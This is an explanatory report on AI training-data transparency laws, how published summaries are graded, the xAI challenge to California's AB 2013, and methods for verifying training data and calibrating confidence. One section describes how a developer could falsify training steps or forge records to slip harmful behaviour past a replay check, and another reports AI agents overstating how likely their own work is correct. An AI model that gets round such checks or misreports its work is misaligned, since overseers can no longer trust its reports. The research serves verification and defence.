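California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems that the public in California can use, including free ones, going back to January 2022. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" on their own websites. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the twelve topics:

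1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
3. the number of data points, as a range or an estimate if necessary;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the datasets include material protected by intellectual property rights or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
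8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data;
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting;
11. when it first used them;
12. whether it used synthetic data.

Several of these questions can be answered yes or no, and for a model trained on the open web, the answer to the copyright question will almost always be yes. The EU template covers sources in more detail. California's questions address more directly why the developer used the data, but the developer decides how much to write.

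Neither law requires a searchable list of works. An illustrator who wonders whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained its Grok model on her drawings might learn from the Californian summary that the company used a certain source during certain years. She would have to find out for herself whether that source included her drawings at the time. The laws also don't require developers to give outsiders access to the data, publish their instructions to labellers, or break the data down by training stage. A researcher could not rebuild the training data from either document.

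According to the preamble to the EU's AI Act, the summary of training data should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should help people with legitimate interests enforce their rights. An illustrator would probably need a more technical document to do that, unless the named sources are small enough to search.

### How good the published summaries are

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that finds and grades these European summaries. With Gahntz, they divided the template into 242 checks, or "metrics", such as whether a summary names the developer and whether it gives the developer's contact details. An evaluator scores each check as 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights the score by importance, and a second person verifies the scores.

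Each document gets two grades, from A+ to F. The transparency grade depends on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade depends on how easily readers can access and understand the information. Checks that don't apply don't count, so a developer that used no synthetic data isn't marked down for not describing any. Optional fields are graded as if they were compulsory, which rewards developers who fill them in.

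The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest of the five documents in the paper, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 for usefulness. It follows the template closely, with every field filled in and a note wherever something did not apply. The evaluators took off a few points for irrelevant additions.

Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33 and 25 per cent. Its "Data Summary" had the wrong section numbers and no section on user data. To the question of whether the developer trained the model on public data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which may be true but doesn't answer the question. However, Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so a summary was not yet due, and the evaluators were unsure whether Microsoft had meant the document as one.

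These percentages are less precise than they look. Blankvoort and colleagues say the overall score is the average of the section scores, but for the usefulness of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 that average is about 70 per cent, while the published score is 86. The weights may also have affected the totals. A difference of half a grade between two models therefore may not mean much. The evaluators also saw only the published documents, so a well-written false summary could get an A. Checking whether a summary is true requires other methods.

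In January 2026, the team could find only four summaries besides the Phi-4 document, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. On 7 August, days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported many more. By 2 December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026) counted 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64. It also listed 46 other models that, by the lab's preliminary analysis, needed a summary but did not seem to have one. The prospect of fines is probably the main reason the large companies started publishing, though developers also released many new models in those months.

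AI developers have published little detail despite the prospect of fines. Of the 64 graded summaries, 49 got C+ or lower for transparency and 27 got D+ or lower for usefulness.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
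| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Six summaries got an A or A+ for transparency, all from small European developers or public projects. They risk less by disclosing their training data. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative make openness part of what they offer, while OpenAI faces lawsuits over its training data, and disclosure would give the plaintiffs evidence. Some developers also have less to disclose. Bria AI, which scored well, trained its image model only on licensed data, so much of the form did not apply to it.

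The August report explains the poor grades. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source without giving the version. The archive comes out in dated versions, so a newspaper that knew which one was used could check whether its articles were in it. No developer listed the websites it had crawled, although the template requires this. Mistral also left out the names of its crawlers, which website owners need to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, so a reader can't tell whether it did. Google covered whole families of models in one document, even when it had trained the models differently.

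The summaries were also hard to find. The lab's researchers found some almost by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. An illustrator with less time to search might reasonably conclude that it did not exist.

The large developers' grades are too close together to give customers much reason to prefer one company over another. A developer with careful data practices gets almost no credit for them if its summary is as vague as everyone else's.

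### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Index that Wan and colleagues compile is broader. It covers what a company discloses anywhere about its main model, not just in one legal form, and includes computing power, testing and use as well as data. A team from Stanford and other universities has published it since 2023.

For the 2025 edition, the team defined 100 indicators, 20 of them about data. It contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports. The team compiled the other six reports from public information, with some help from an AI agent, and checked the agent's findings by hand. It also gave companies a chance to respond to their scores.

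The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. Training data was among the weakest areas. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, which matters because a model can score high on questions whose answers were in its training data.

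The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change in transparency, since the team changed many of the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) explains that the team wanted to give points only for useful information. The team also scored four companies for the first time, and they did badly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

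Participation also affects the scores. In 2024, companies had to submit reports to take part, and each disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. That year 74 per cent of the companies that the team approached agreed to submit a report, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. Part of the decline in scores therefore reflects less willingness to submit reports, but part reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

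The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) did much better than the rest, and earned roughly five times as many points on the resources that went into their models. This may be because a bank or hospital, unlike a person using a chatbot, can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers. Other differences between these four companies and the rest could also explain the gap.

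The Index and the Dublin grades do not always match. On 2 December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries included four of IBM's Granite models and two of Writer's. One of the Writer models was Palmyra X5, which had earned the company its place in the Index's top three (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). Both companies may have published much of the information elsewhere, but a copyright owner looking for the European form will not find it.

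No 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December. The last edition covered models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, which the companies have since replaced, so its scores are a poor guide to what those companies disclose about their current models.

### The case for secrecy

Three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing it. The company argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that developers spend heavily on finding good data, especially data their competitors lack, and that unusual data can give a model unusual abilities. It said the law would force it to hand competitors "a roadmap", while consumers would gain little because they care more about a model's performance than about the datasets behind it.

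Disclosing the sources of training data could help a developer's competitors. If a rival learned that a model was good at chemistry because its developer had licensed a particular archive, the rival could license the same archive without paying for the experiments that had shown its value. A court could not make the information secret again. Future developers might then spend less on finding good data, since they could wait for others to find it.

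American law treats some trade secrets as property, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without compensation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that xAI's case is helped because AB2013 also covers models from before its enactment, when developers could still expect confidentiality. But xAI has to show that the summary AB2013 requires would contain real secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published theirs with no obvious difficulty. xAI itself had posted a limited summary the day after it sued, which it said revealed none of its secrets.

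The company also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that it is too vague to follow. The vagueness argument has some merit because, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) notes, neither the law nor any official guidance explains how much detail a "high-level" summary needs.

In response to the free-speech claim, California argues that the summaries are factual information about a product, like many other disclosures the state can require of businesses, and that they help people compare systems and see where biases or limitations may come from. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, argues in a brief supporting the state that courts should be lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

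On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written mostly about the industry in general and had not claimed, for example, that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. He also noticed that the company used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint while arguing that it was unclear.

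On speech, Judge Bernal thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, so California has to show that the law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He was not convinced that the information would be useless to consumers. He was less sure whether the law demanded too much, since neither side had yet produced much evidence. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but it needed to show that it was likely to win.

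xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In the summary of its brief in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company maintains that "consumer curiosity" is the only interest California has put forward and that this is not enough. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November, and none seems to have followed in the first days of December. Developers still have to comply in the meantime.

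California's defense of AB 2013 may limit the law's value. The state's lawyers told the appeals court that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. OpenAI's summary, as Popular AI describes it, mentions public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives a start date of around 2018. Apart from the date, most large AI companies could publish the same text. If such a summary is enough to comply, the law endangers no trade secrets, but consumers comparing chatbots will learn very little. Requiring named sources and quantities would make the summaries more useful but would also strengthen xAI's trade-secret argument.

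One solution is to give different readers different amounts of detail. Sokhansanj mentions SB 53, another Californian law on AI, which lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Similarly, a regulator or an independent auditor could read the full record under a duty of confidentiality while the public got a summary. This would protect xAI's roadmap from rivals and let a regulator examine the filtering rule in the triage example, but the illustrator would still have to rely on someone else to look for her drawings.

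### Why the developer chose these data

Will Orr, who studies how people make datasets, objects that a list of contents does not show why the developer chose those data and left out others. This objection would apply even to a complete list of sources.

Suppose two companies each train a triage tool on records from nine hospitals. One chose hospitals with different equipment, in rural and urban areas, serving rich and poor patients. The other used hospitals that were already its customers. The companies' summaries of their training data might look almost the same, but the manager of a small rural hospital has much more reason to expect the first tool to work there. If she knew how each company had chosen its hospitals, she would know what to ask the second one.

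Existing forms partly meet the objection. A datasheet begins with the reasons for making the dataset, and AB 2013 covers both how the data serve the system's purpose and why the developer processed them. But a company can simply answer "to improve the system's performance", which is the reason for nearly all training data. A useful answer would describe the alternatives the company rejected, which neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires.

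O'Neill's worry about invented reasons also applies here, because developers make many choices about data for convenience, to save money or to meet a deadline. The triage company might write that it removed incomplete records "to ensure data quality", while an engineer's note from that day might record that the software crashed on blank fields and nobody had time to fix it. The note is much more useful to a buyer, because she can learn from it that the company never considered which patients it was excluding. Developers could keep such notes as they work and show them to an auditor, but few will want to publish them.

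## Checking that a statement about training data is true

A developer that trained an image model on an illustrator's drawings could publish a summary of its training data that omits the drawings, and nobody could tell from the summary alone. How much an outsider can check depends on what else the developer releases. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures into levels, from written descriptions to the data itself.

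| Level | What the developer provides | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Description | An account of the datasets and how the developer got them | Very little. A false account may come to light only if a worker, supplier or customer complains |
| Membership queries | A yes or no on whether a given document is in the data | Whether her own work is there, provided the answers are honest |
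| Partial access | Samples, or some of the datasets | The quality of what she sees, and to some extent whether the model trained on it |
| Full access | All the data for at least one part of training | Anything in the files, but not whether the developer held other files back |

The European and Californian summaries are descriptions. When Shen and colleagues wrote in January 2026, they knew of no policy that required membership queries.

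### Why "nothing else was used" is harder to test

Suppose the triage company states that it trained its tool on records from nine hospitals and no others. An auditor who has those records can look for signs that the tool was trained on them. To detect the use of records from a tenth hospital, she would have to guess which hospital and get its records too. Shen and colleagues borrow two terms from statistics, using precision for whether the disclosed data were used and recall for whether all the data used were disclosed.

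If the auditor finds no sign of the tenth hospital's records, that proves little, because a model can learn from a document without leaving a trace that outsiders can detect. This makes it hard to verify many of the promises people care about, such as a developer's promise that it used no pirated books, no private medical records, or none of the questions on which it later tested the model.

Even a statement that outsiders can check may not achieve much. Shen and colleagues describe three gaps between data-transparency laws and their aims. One is the specification gap, the difference between what a law requires and what is needed to achieve its goal. AB 2013, for example, requires developers to state only whether the data include copyrighted works, so the illustrator would still need membership queries.

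Companies must disclose more about their training data than anyone makes sure is accurate. Nutrition labels on American food, to which campaigners often compare AI summaries, have been poorly enforced. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 per cent of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking random samples, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 puts no agency in charge of enforcement, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A copyright suit could cost far more, so breaking the disclosure law may be cheaper for a company than revealing data that could get it sued.

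Finally, accurate disclosure does not always lead to better behaviour. Customers can't punish a developer for training on copyrighted news articles if every model that writes good news stories was trained on them too. Companies may also respond in ways that protect only themselves. After American food labels had to declare sesame, more products listed it, because declaring too much was less risky for a company than declaring too little. An AI developer can similarly write that its data "may include" almost anything.

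### Searching the data

The most direct check is to search the training data, which is possible only if the developer has published it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, does this for its OLMo language models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that links a model's responses to the documents it trained on. For one OLMo model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It works as follows:

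1. It finds the longest runs of tokens in the response that also appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the runs that would be least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words. It keeps about one run for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. For each run, it fetches up to ten documents.
4. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how well they match the whole conversation.

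The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to search the training data for matches to a typical response. The researchers sorted every position in the data in advance by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. In one example, the model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found web pages with the same words, and a user could open them and decide whether to believe them.

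Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the response, or that the response is true. A common phrase may appear in many documents, and the model may have learned it from any of them. OLMoTrace also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, so on longer snippets the tool ranked the true source much lower than another method did.

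An illustrator or novelist who searches a published dataset and finds nothing learns only that it contains no exact copy of what she searched for. She also has to trust that the developer published everything. Someone with enough computing power could test this by retraining the model from the published data and comparing the result with the original, but for a large model that would be very expensive.

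### Looking for traces in the model

Most developers keep their data secret, so outsiders have to look for evidence in the model's behaviour. The simplest method is extraction. A novelist might give a chatbot the first lines of a chapter and see whether it continues the text word for word. If it reproduces several distinctive pages, it was almost certainly trained on the novel or on something that quotes it at length.

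Reproducing a short passage is weaker evidence that a model trained on it than reproducing a long one. Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models completed passages word for word although the passages were not in their training data, apparently by combining fragments. Failure to extract a passage is even weaker evidence that the model didn't train on it, because models can memorise text without reproducing it, and even determined attackers can't extract everything a model trained on.

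Membership inference is more sensitive. It relies on the fact that a model tends to predict a document better if that document was in its training data. Some documents, such as standard legal notices, are easy for any model to predict, so a good test compares the model with a reference model that is as similar as possible but was not trained on the document.

Many early tests of the method were misleading because researchers used old documents as the ones the model had seen and recent documents as the ones it had not. A program could tell the two groups apart by subject and style without looking at the model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem in an experiment on an OLMo model with a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

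The researchers put together 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair the model would train on. Then they reran a late stage of the model's official training with the chosen documents inserted. Ai2 had already published a version trained on the same data in the same order without those documents, which served as an almost perfect reference model. Their main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared only once.

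Training clearly left a trace. In 85 per cent of these pairs, the inserted document became more predictable by a larger margin than its partner did. But the trace was usually too faint to identify a single document. When the researchers set the test to wrongly flag 1 per cent of the documents the model had not been trained on, it correctly flagged only 3.8 per cent of the documents the model had been trained on. Without a reference model, none of the tests they tried correctly flagged more than 1.6 per cent.

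These rates are especially bad for anyone searching a large collection. Suppose a publisher tests 100,000 documents, and a developer used 200 of them. The better test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 998, so more than 99% of the accusations would be false.

Text is easier to detect when the model has seen it repeatedly. The test caught about 79 per cent of scientific papers that the model saw eight times, although this estimate comes from only about 100 pairs. Testing a collection together also helps, because small traces add up. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. They would need 87 pairs for the same chance if they used an earlier published version of the model as the reference, which an outsider could actually obtain.

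A newspaper with thousands of articles could collect that many, but it would also need comparable articles that the developer had never used, such as unpublished drafts. Otherwise it might mistake similarity for copying. In the experiment, scientific papers outside the training data also became more predictable, because the model had been trained on similar papers. That gain in predictability was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from training on a particular paper.

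Other results suggest that success depends heavily on the data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 tests on several sizes of OLMo model. The best had an average score of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Collections of maths problems were much easier to detect than other material. When the researchers used documents that differed in style or subject from the training data, some scores changed by as much as 0.42, which is enough to make a test that does no better than guessing look excellent.

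Membership inference works better on fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on a smaller dataset. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They identified 66.3 per cent of the training examples at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A hospital that suspects a company of fine-tuning a model on its records may therefore have a better chance of confirming it than a novelist whose book was one of millions.

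### Signing the record

If outsiders can't reliably reconstruct how a model was trained, developers could keep better evidence during training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that a developer sign a record of the datasets, code, settings and equipment it used, and link the record to the finished model file.

The developer computes a digest of the file, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered even one byte. It puts the digest in the record and adds a digital signature. A hospital that downloads the model can compute the digest again, compare the two and check the signature. If something is missing or doesn't match, the hospital's software could block the file or set it aside for a person to examine.

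The hospital then knows who signed the record, that nobody has changed it since, and that it belongs to this file and not an earlier version. But the record could still be false, because a developer can sign a false list of datasets as easily as a true one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about programs that fetch information from the web. Secure computing can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is correct.

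Signing probably makes lying riskier, since the developer can't later deny what it claimed or quietly rewrite it. How much it helps in practice is unknown. Tan and colleagues offer a design and a plan to test it, but no results yet. A hospital can also check signatures only if developers provide them.

### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private data it used. For training, the developer first publishes a commitment, which works like a digest and ties the developer to a particular dataset without revealing it. The developer then proves that each update of the model followed from the committed data and the previous version of the model. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), software can combine the proofs for all the steps into one certificate for the whole run.

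Such a certificate would largely solve the problem of showing that no other data was used. If the model started from random numbers and every update used only the committed data, it could not have been trained on anything else. However, the developer has to reveal its training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this procedure is often a trade secret and is part of what the verifier checks.

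The main obstacle is computing time. *zkDL* (2023) describes its method as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. The method took a little under a second to prove each update to a model with 10 million parameters, and large language models have thousands of times as many.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove because the developer can leave the original model unchanged and train only a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving one such training step took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about two to three and a half days. Checking the result would take less than a fifth of a second. But the proof covers only the add-on, so it doesn't show what data the original model was trained on.

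A developer can also offer a more limited proof. In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) consider full proofs of training impractical for large language models. Their system links a model to a dataset that an authority, such as a hospital, has approved and signed, without proving every training step. They describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to the approved data. This is good evidence that the data were used, but much weaker evidence that the developer used nothing else.

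### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the cost by recording every step but checking only a random sample. A recording program runs alongside the training program on the developer's own computers. The procedure is roughly this:

1. **Fix the starting point.** The program records digests of the model's starting state and of the code that will update it. The verifier gets a copy of the starting state. The system also measures the size of the code, since a developer could otherwise hide training data inside it.
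2. **Commit to each step.** Before an update, the program records a digest of the data for that step and compact fingerprints of the model's parameters and the optimiser's state. The optimiser is the part of the training program that decides how to adjust the parameters, and its state is what it remembers from earlier steps.
3. **Record the result.** After the update, the program records new fingerprints of the parameters and the optimiser's state.
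4. **Draw a number.** The program computes a random-looking number from the records it has just made. This number determines whether it will replay the step, so the developer can't know which steps are safe to falsify until it has committed to them.
5. **Replay the step if chosen.** The program runs the update again from the same starting point and data. It compares the fingerprint of the parameters, the complete state of the optimiser and one parameter chosen at random.
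6. **Chain the records.** Each record contains a digest of the one before it and a signature made with a key that the program uses only once. If the developer later changes, removes or inserts a record, the chain no longer fits together.
7. **Check the released model.** The verifier computes the fingerprint of the finished model, finds it in the chain, and checks the signatures, links and results of the replays.

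The program also records a fingerprint of every short stretch of text in the training data. Someone who wrote a set of exam questions could compute fingerprints of her questions in the same way and search the record for them. If the record is sound and has no match, the developer did not train the model on that exact wording during the recorded run. She could miss a paraphrase or translation, because it would have different fingerprints.

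#### How many false steps it catches

If the program replays each step independently with probability *p*, and a replay always exposes a false step, then a false step goes undetected with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *k* false steps all go undetected is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| False steps | Chance of detection, replaying 1% of steps | Chance of detection, replaying 5% of steps |
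|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | almost 100% |

A verifier who replays a random 1 per cent of training steps has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 300 false steps, whether the run has 10,000 steps or a million.

A developer that could discard failed runs and start again would need about 20 attempts on average to get 300 false steps past the check. To prevent this, the verifier has to register each attempt in advance and count an abandoned run as a failure.

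A developer who wants to cheat does best to falsify as few training steps as possible. In the OLMo training that Banaei and colleagues reran, one step used about 2 million tokens, enough text for a shelf of novels. In principle, a single false step could replace the whole model with one trained elsewhere. If the program replays only 1 per cent of steps, Liu and Sharma's proof guarantees at most a 1 per cent chance of catching that false step.

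A replay can also miss a false step. The fingerprint of the parameters is compressed, so a developer could look for changes to the parameters that leave it the same. The replay would then depend on its other comparisons, and checking one parameter at random is unlikely to catch a change that affects only a few. The formal guarantee is therefore weaker than the table suggests. Liu and Sharma tried to make such changes to a model with 100 million parameters, but the fingerprint still detected every altered version they report.

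#### What the tests showed

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. With about 1 per cent of steps replayed, it was almost certain to catch developers who added, removed or swapped enough training text to plant harmful behaviour. An earlier statistical method often missed added text. However, the researchers spread the false data evenly through the run, and cheating concentrated in a few steps would be harder to catch.

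In the researchers' main test, which trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two processors, the system made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. The two-processor setup suits the system because processors that share a model spend time waiting for each other, and the system can record during those waits. The researchers took these measurements over short runs, and the leading commercial models are far larger, so the figures may not hold for them.

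The check depends on nobody being able to forge the part of the recording program that signs the records. Because the replays take place on the developer's computers, the verifier relies on this program to report them accurately. Liu and Sharma protect it by scrambling its code and having it check itself for tampering, but a large company would have plenty of time and skilled engineers to reverse-engineer it. They asked an AI agent to produce a false record that would pass, and it failed after eight hours, though they acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit. A cryptographic proof that the program had run correctly could replace the assumption, but would be slower.

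The record also doesn't cover what the starting model had already learned. A company that fine-tunes an existing model on licensed drawings can prove that the fine-tuning used only those drawings, but the original model may have trained on thousands of pirated ones.

### Consent, pay and suitability

None of these methods can establish whether people agreed to the use of their data. A model behaves the same whether or not an illustrator gave permission. Akgül and colleagues' system can link training data to a list of licences, but its proof would still be valid if someone had entered the wrong licence. To find out whether the illustrator agreed, an investigator would have to read the contracts or ask the illustrator.

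Testing a model also cannot reveal the pay and working conditions of the people who labelled its data. Shen and colleagues mention investigations into the conditions of Kenyan workers who labelled traumatic material for AI companies without job security. Shen and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to rely on complaints. Workers would then need somewhere to complain and protection if they do.

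Proving which data a tool was trained on doesn't show that the data suited its purpose. The triage company could give a valid proof of exactly which hospital visits it used, even though the rule had deleted many older patients' records. An auditor with full access to the original records could discover the deletion, but she couldn't conclude from it that the tool was bad for older patients. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can compensate for missing groups by giving the remaining examples more weight in training. The auditor would have to test the tool on older patients to find out whether the company had managed that.

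## Producing a confidence figure that can be believed

The auditor would learn from testing the triage tool on older patients how often it is wrong about them as a group. A nurse treating one 80-year-old would rather know how likely the tool is to be right about him. Confidence, the probability a system gives that its answer is right, can differ from one patient to the next. It is also easy to produce. Most chatbots will give a figure such as "95 per cent" when a user asks how sure they are, but the figure may have little to do with how often they are right.

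### Calibration and separation

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence, nine in ten should be right. Nobody can check this on a single answer, so the developer needs a batch of answers it knows to be right or wrong.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls expected calibration error (ECE) the most common measure. The developer sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

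ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |*c_b* − *a_b*|

Here *n_b* of the *n* answers fall in bin *b*, *c_b* is their average confidence, and *a_b* is the share that are right. The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p_i* in each answer and the outcome *y_i*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p_i* − *y_i*)²

Lower is better on both.

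Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60 per cent, of which 60 are right. The first group is overconfident by 20 points and the second is well calibrated. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is half of 0.20, or 0.10. For the Brier score, each right answer in the first group scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.25. The second group averages 0.24, so the overall Brier score is 0.245. If the developer relabels the first group "70 per cent", that group's average falls to 0.21 and the overall score to 0.225.

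Most of the Brier score remains after the correction. In a group with confidence *c* and a share *a* of right answers, the average score is (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). Relabelling removes the first term by setting *c* equal to *a*. The second term depends on how evenly the group is split between right and wrong answers, which relabelling does not change.

A third metric, AUROC, measures only this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

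| Labels on the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 65% on every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |

The last row is perfectly calibrated, since 130 of the 200 answers are right, but a user who sees "65 per cent" every time cannot tell which answers to check.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave 100 difficult programming tasks to AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps, and then asked a second copy of the same model how likely the finished work was to be correct. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73 per cent, but only 35 per cent of the attempts had succeeded. A standard statistical correction cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC stayed at only 0.58, because the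 correction did not change the order of the estimates. An engineer with the corrected figures could predict roughly how many attempts would fail, but could not reliably tell which ones.

A weakness of ECE is that it depends on how answers are binned. If a system is 20 points overconfident on one group of answers and 20 points underconfident on another of the same size, its ECE is 0.20 when the groups are in separate bins and zero when they share one.

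### Four sources of a figure

A program that chooses from a fixed list of answers, such as "urgent" and "can wait", usually calculates a probability for each one anyway. A language model writes free text, so the developer has to decide where the confidence figure will come from.

| Source | Extra cost | Access needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | The model's probability for each token, which many companies withhold | They measure how predictable the wording is |
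| The model's own statement | A few more words of output | None beyond ordinary use | Usually overconfident, and sensitive to how the question is put |
| Agreement among repeated answers | One full run per answer | None beyond ordinary use | The model may repeat the same mistake |
| A separately trained estimator | Many examples with known outcomes | Records of the model's work, or its internal calculations | May not suit cases unlike its training examples |

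A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, so a developer can combine the probabilities of an answer's tokens into a confidence figure. A correct answer can still get a low figure if there are many good ways to phrase it. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources of confidence figures on long research tasks, using five models and three sets of questions. In all 15 combinations of model and question set, the model's final stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than any measure based on token probabilities.

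That is a good result for the second source, which many researchers distrust. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this objection. It reports that several models contained a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy that was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal reduced the calibration error. A deployer can't make this adjustment if it can only send questions to a model over the internet.

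It also helps to ask the model for a number, because models seldom express uncertainty unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in only 25 per cent of their wrong answers and 11 per cent of their right ones. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

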